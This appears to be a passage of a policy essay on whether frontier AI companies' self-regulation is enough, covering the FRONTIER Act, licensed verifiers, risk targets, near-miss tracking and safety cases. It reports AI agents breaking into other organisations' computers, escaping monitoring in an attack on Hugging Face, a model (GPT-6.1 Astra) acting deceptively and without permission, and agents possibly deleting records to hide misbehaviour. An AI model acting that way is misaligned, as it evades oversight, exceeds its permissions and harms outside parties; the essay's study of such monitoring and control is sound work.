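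Some of the companies' requests would go well beyond their current obligations. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory monitoring and for alignment tests that models must pass before release. A week later, it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for legal power to block dangerous models, with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic's June framework opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own strongest proposals.

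But companies risk little by asking for a strict law before Congress is ready to pass one. A better test is whether they support strong provisions when legislators settle the details. So far the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. One option in its June framework would let an agency ban further releases by a company that had skipped a required evaluation. Its later draft, as Baker Botts describes it, would let the government block a model only over a near-term catastrophic risk. Barring every other federal agency from suspending a model would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one against Fable 5.

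### Private evaluators with a government licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private organisations with the expertise to verify AI companies' safety measures. Each applicant would give a new Commerce Department official a plan for testing those measures, correcting failures and keeping its methods up to date. The official would license applicants they found competent and independent of the AI industry. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce.

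The company would still choose and pay its verifier. Companies also pay their auditors in Illinois, and Bullock warns that this will lead to a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause the least trouble. To prevent such a race, the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out, so verifiers would have a reason to put warnings in writing.

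Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how often the government catches a bad assessment. Suppose leniency wins a verifier a contract worth $10 million, but losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency is then profitable on average unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. Catastrophes are rare, so a regulator that examined the verifier's work only after one would probably not make the chance that high. To do so, the regulator would have to recheck some assessments itself. Anthropic's framework suggests going further by rating evaluators, assigning the best ones to companies at random and paying them from a common fund.

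The government would gain expertise without having to hire all the experts itself, and companies would deal with specialists whose methods could change faster than a statute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competition between verifiers will work better than trying to write perfect rules and freezing them in place. The bill would also make the Secretary's temporary orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would have the right to a hearing and to challenge an order in court.

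Companies risk leaks of trade secrets, and an official could stop a valuable product. Critics of the industry fear that verifiers will depend on the companies they check, a concern the bill addresses by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Gottheimer told an audience in Washington that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This objection is most convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. It matters less for routine checks of whether a company monitors its own agents.

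The standard is also a compromise, because verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model was expected to produce $2 trillion in benefits but carried a 1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $1 trillion, so the model could pass, although many of the people exposed would refuse that gamble. Even a perfectly enforced FRONTIER Act might therefore not provide adequate protection in the strict sense.

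### Have AI laws changed what companies do?

There is little evidence yet that binding rules have protected better, mainly because most of the laws are new. The European Commission has had its powers only since August, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

SB 53 has been in force for longer, and its early record is unimpressive. xAI complies by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", which describes its safety practices only in general terms. xAI had already published a framework in August 2025, before California passed the law. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 didn't prevent this, because it lets companies change their frameworks as long as they publish a justification. The law was also in force when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers.

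These examples are evidence against laws that mainly require companies to publish documents. They are much weaker evidence about compulsory monitoring, licensed verifiers or a regulator as powerful as the one that closed Peach Bottom, because no American AI company has yet had to follow such rules. The clearest case of legal compulsion in 2026 was the order against Fable 5, which relied on export controls rather than an AI law. Anthropic obeyed it, so a direct order can stop a model quickly. It is not yet known whether regular inspections would lead companies to fix problems before such an order was needed.

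## What evidence would settle the question?

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the companies' experts are doing enough. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and four years is too short a period to learn much about rare events. We can learn more from near misses, and from how companies behave when safety would cost them money.

### Four years without a catastrophe

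If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, then the probability of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.53, so at 95% confidence the record is compatible with a risk as high as 53% a year.

The true risk may be nowhere near 53%, but people who think it is low need reasons other than the record. The limit falls slowly as the record gets longer:

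| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For long records, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of years. Even the last row isn't very reassuring, because at 1% a year a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within 69 years.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Suppose the risk was 0.1% in the first year and then doubled every year. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 98.5%, so the record would probably look as good as it does now. But the chance of a catastrophe in the following five years would be 42%. The risk could also fall if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. We can't tell from past years which of these is happening, because those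 years mostly involved weaker models that had access to fewer computers.

### Numerical risk targets

Other dangerous industries put a number on the risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

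Engineers calculate a plane's risk of failure from the failure rates of its parts, because testing one plane for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation works only if engineers know how often each part fails and whether one fault could disable both systems.

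No AI company or government appears to have set a target of this kind for frontier models. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to define when a severe risk would be intolerable, but they could do so by describing a model's capabilities. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill specify how much harm would count as a catastrophe but set no limit on its probability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's recent plan for companies to demonstrate their safeguards at a series of capability thresholds, which OpenAI has not specified exactly.

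Koessler and colleagues think a stated limit on risk would make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how much money the model could make. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders could then see when a company relaxed its standards. Without a stated limit, a company still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but nobody else can tell what that level is.

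The main objection is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. Suppose a government wanted the chance of a successful biological attack using a model's help to be at most 1 in 10,000 each year, and expected 100 people a year to attempt one. Each attempt could then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. But if 300 novices all failed in a laboratory trial, the government could conclude only that the chance of success was below about 1%, which is 10,000 times the limit.

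A risk target could also tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards, and using risk targets to help set those thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the targets, since the public bears the risk.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but companies haven't done it. Better science alone would not fix the second kind. Evidence that companies had fixed them would support the industry-led approach even before the science improved.

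### Measuring near misses

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, can learn about meltdowns without waiting for them to happen. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimate how close each serious fault at a power plant came to damaging the reactor core. In 1978 a government review recommended studying such events, and the NRC set up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

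The process starts with reports that plants must file by law. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these a year and sets aside about 85% as minor. Analysts examine the rest, using a computer model of the plant where necessary. They enter what failed and calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. If a part was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

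The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event at a nuclear plant as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least one in a million. If the chance is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls the event a "significant" precursor and reports it to Congress. When a plant in Texas lost its outside power supply in July 2024, its backup systems started, and the estimate was 4 in a million. The estimate for the corroded reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in 2002 was 6 in a thousand, 1,500 times as high. Davis-Besse is the most recent significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list.

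These scores provide far more data than meltdowns do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme covered 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 scored above one in a million and 26 above one in a thousand. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors over the latest decade, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count of incidents can mislead.

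Suppose an industry has ten near misses a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The expected risk is about 1% a year. Researchers could make that estimate after one year of data instead of 300. Regulators can also set targets for near misses. In 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was aiming for no more than one significant precursor to a nuclear accident a year.

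A near-miss programme for AI would face two difficulties. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves keep a fault from becoming a meltdown, but nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped AI agent might cause a catastrophe. An AI model might also try to hide its faults, unlike a nuclear plant. Any such programme would therefore miss some of the most worrying cases.

Investigators could still use a cruder score, based on how many safeguards had failed and how many were left. An agent stopped by the first barrier would score low, while one that escaped, went unmonitored and reached another organisation's computers would score high. By this measure, the attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning whatever the agents intended, because Hugging Face's own staff cut off their access. METR's collection of 44 incidents would be a useful start, but researchers would also need cases from companies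 that don't volunteer them.

The NRC can track near misses partly because plants must by law report them. It keeps the analysis independent of the staff who license reactors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes a public database of every precursor since the programme began. AI companies could voluntarily create a similar database. But if they choose which incidents to report, a low count may only mean that they reported few of them. Defenders of the industry-led approach may therefore need a reporting law to prove that it works.

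### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence about a particular system together in one argument before anyone takes a risk with it. British nuclear operators have used safety cases since 1965. A safety case for continuing to train an AI model might rest on three claims:

- The model can't reach the internet.
- If it does, a monitor will alert staff within 30 minutes.
- The staff will then stop the training.

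Each claim needs its own evidence. The company could support the first by reporting how often its most capable models tried to break out and failed, and the third by holding unannounced drills. OpenAI's June incident shows why the third claim needs evidence, since staff received an alert and let the test continue.

Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments. A company can argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. As models become more capable, the first argument fails more often, and companies have to rely on the other two.

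In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, covers technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model can behave in unexpected ways.

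The focus on training answers part of an objection from three researchers at the University of York. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize work on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, and passing a final test is only one part of the argument that they are safe. They argue that a safety case for AI should begin early in development and last until the company retires the model.

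They also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a document to confirm a decision they have already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for related reasons, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case does collect evidence throughout development. Both sides would presumably reject a document if nobody with the power to stop the project had seriously tried to refute it.

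By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow releases, but the possible reviewers it names are OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. If outside experts rejected a safety case and OpenAI then decided not to continue, that would be much better evidence than a series of approvals.

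### How the conditions combine

In the earlier example, foresight, remedy, adoption and coverage each held 90% of the time, independently, so all four held together 66% of the time. Detection caught 90% of the remaining failures, which raised the rate of successful protection to 97%. If detection catches only half of those failures, the rate falls to 83% (0.66 + 0.5 × 0.34).

Small differences in how often protection succeeds matter when dangers keep arising. If it succeeds 83% of the time, the chance that it succeeds against all of ten separate dangers is 15%. At 97%, the chance is about 70%.

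To reach 99% when detection catches half of all failures, each of the other four conditions would have to hold about 99.5% of the time. If detection catches nine in ten, 97.4% is enough. Better detection is therefore valuable partly because it allows the other conditions to fail more often.

The weakest assumption here is that the four conditions are independent, and dropping it could make the result better or worse. A company that is careful about one thing is probably careful about others, and if the conditions always held or failed together, all four would hold 90% of the time instead of 66%. But if deadline pressure disabled detection whenever another condition failed, detection would add no protection, even if the monitors worked perfectly on ordinary days.

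Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the calculation can't show whether expert effort is enough, but it does show which evidence would be most useful. The four conditions can't all hold more often than the least likely one does. If coverage holds half the time, for example, the combined probability can't exceed 50%, even with perfect foresight, remedies and adoption. Evidence that one condition usually fails could therefore matter more than good news about the other three, unless detection makes up for the failure.

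### Observations that would change the argument

For each condition, some observations would favour relying on the industry's experts and others would count against it:

| Condition | Would favour reliance | Would count against it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Companies publish predictions of a new model's failures, and most serious failures turn out to be among them | Most serious failures surprise the company | Independent researchers with dated predictions and incident records |
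| Remedy | A safeguard survives attacks by outside experts and still works on the next model | A fix passes the developer's tests, but the problem returns | Government testing bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Adoption | A company makes a costly pause before any incident while rivals continue | A company finds a serious danger and releases the model on schedule | Embedded evaluators who can see decisions and interview staff |
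| Coverage | The least careful company with a dangerous model uses adequate safeguards | A company outside the voluntary agreements releases an equally capable model without them | Anyone with the skill to test publicly available models |
| Detection | Companies find most incidents themselves, before harm occurs | Victims or journalists keep finding them first | A public register, with evaluators who test the monitors |

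The recent evidence on foresight is mixed. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI had not foreseen these failures, but it noticed them during limited internal use, before the public could use the model. It paused access, wrote new tests and later restored some access. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' safety frameworks and gave most of them a score near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

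GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, shows why remedies also need to be tested on later models. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Its predecessor's improvements had therefore not fully carried over, although OpenAI noticed this.

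Adoption is the condition for which a single event could provide the most evidence. Suppose that, before any incident and while rivals continued, a careful company would make a costly pause in 60% of the situations that called for one, and a careless company in 10%. If we initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless, one such pause would raise the chance that it was careful from 50% to 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). After a widely reported attack, almost any company might pause. If the figures were then 90% and 70%, a pause would raise the chance to only 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6).

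The events of 2026 were a less clean test than this. OpenAI's August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, and Altman called the later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra normal business because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as a safety reason. A decision to delay a model because it endangered outsiders, even though customers would have liked it, would be stronger evidence. The company would also have to publish an estimate of what the delay cost.

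To assess coverage, researchers could measure how long a dangerous capability takes to spread. If one company restricts a model and an equally capable one without safeguards appears three months later, the restriction has given defenders three months. Researchers could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they would often learn about private models only after release.

Detection is difficult to judge because nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. Ecologists face a similar problem when counting fish in a lake, and their method could help. Suppose a company searches its records and finds 40 incidents, while outside evaluators search the same records separately and find 30. If 20 incidents are on both lists, the evaluators found half of the company's 40. This suggests they also found about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 60. The two searches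 found 50 between them, so about 10 would remain undiscovered.

This estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both groups to find, for example because an agent deleted its records. Evaluators could check for this by planting realistic examples of concealed misbehaviour. The method also requires complete records and two independent searches, so a company that wanted to prove it was good at detecting incidents would have to give outsiders broad access.

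Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could define what counts as an incident so that companies' figures are comparable. It should not be the only body that collects the figures, because its founders would be judging themselves.

### Comparing places with different laws

Evidence about companies' behaviour would help show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Researchers need a comparison to show whether binding rules would do better. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have chosen different rules with different start dates, which looks like a natural experiment.

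Researchers should be able to see some effects of regulation. They could check whether companies report incidents faster where the law sets a deadline, or whether they delay features in Europe that they release elsewhere. Because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, researchers could also record each company's practices now and see what changes. If companies fixed problems just before the first audits, that would be good evidence that the audits mattered, especially if developers the law doesn't cover made no similar change.

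But comparing harm in Illinois and Texas would show very little about the effect of the Illinois law. Companies usually train one model and sell it in many places, so an audit in Illinois could make the same model safer in Texas. If both states became equally safe, researchers might wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing. An attack could also start in one state and damage computers in another.

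Incident counts can also mislead, because a state that requires companies to disclose incidents will probably record more of them than a state that doesn't, even if its companies are safer. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on reporting rules, such as how often outside testers can defeat companies' safeguards.

Comparing companies instead of places avoids some of these problems. Many of the proposed rules apply only above a certain size, so researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. But only a few companies build frontier models, and the largest have no close equivalent below the threshold. Chinese developers that don't operate in America are a poor comparison too, because they differ in their customers, computing power and the other laws they must obey.

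A comparison of this kind could show whether a law makes companies monitor more of their riskiest work or stop sooner after a warning. Catastrophes are too rare for it to measure their risk directly, so researchers would still have to estimate how much each change in behavior reduces that risk. A record of near misses would make those estimates far more convincing.
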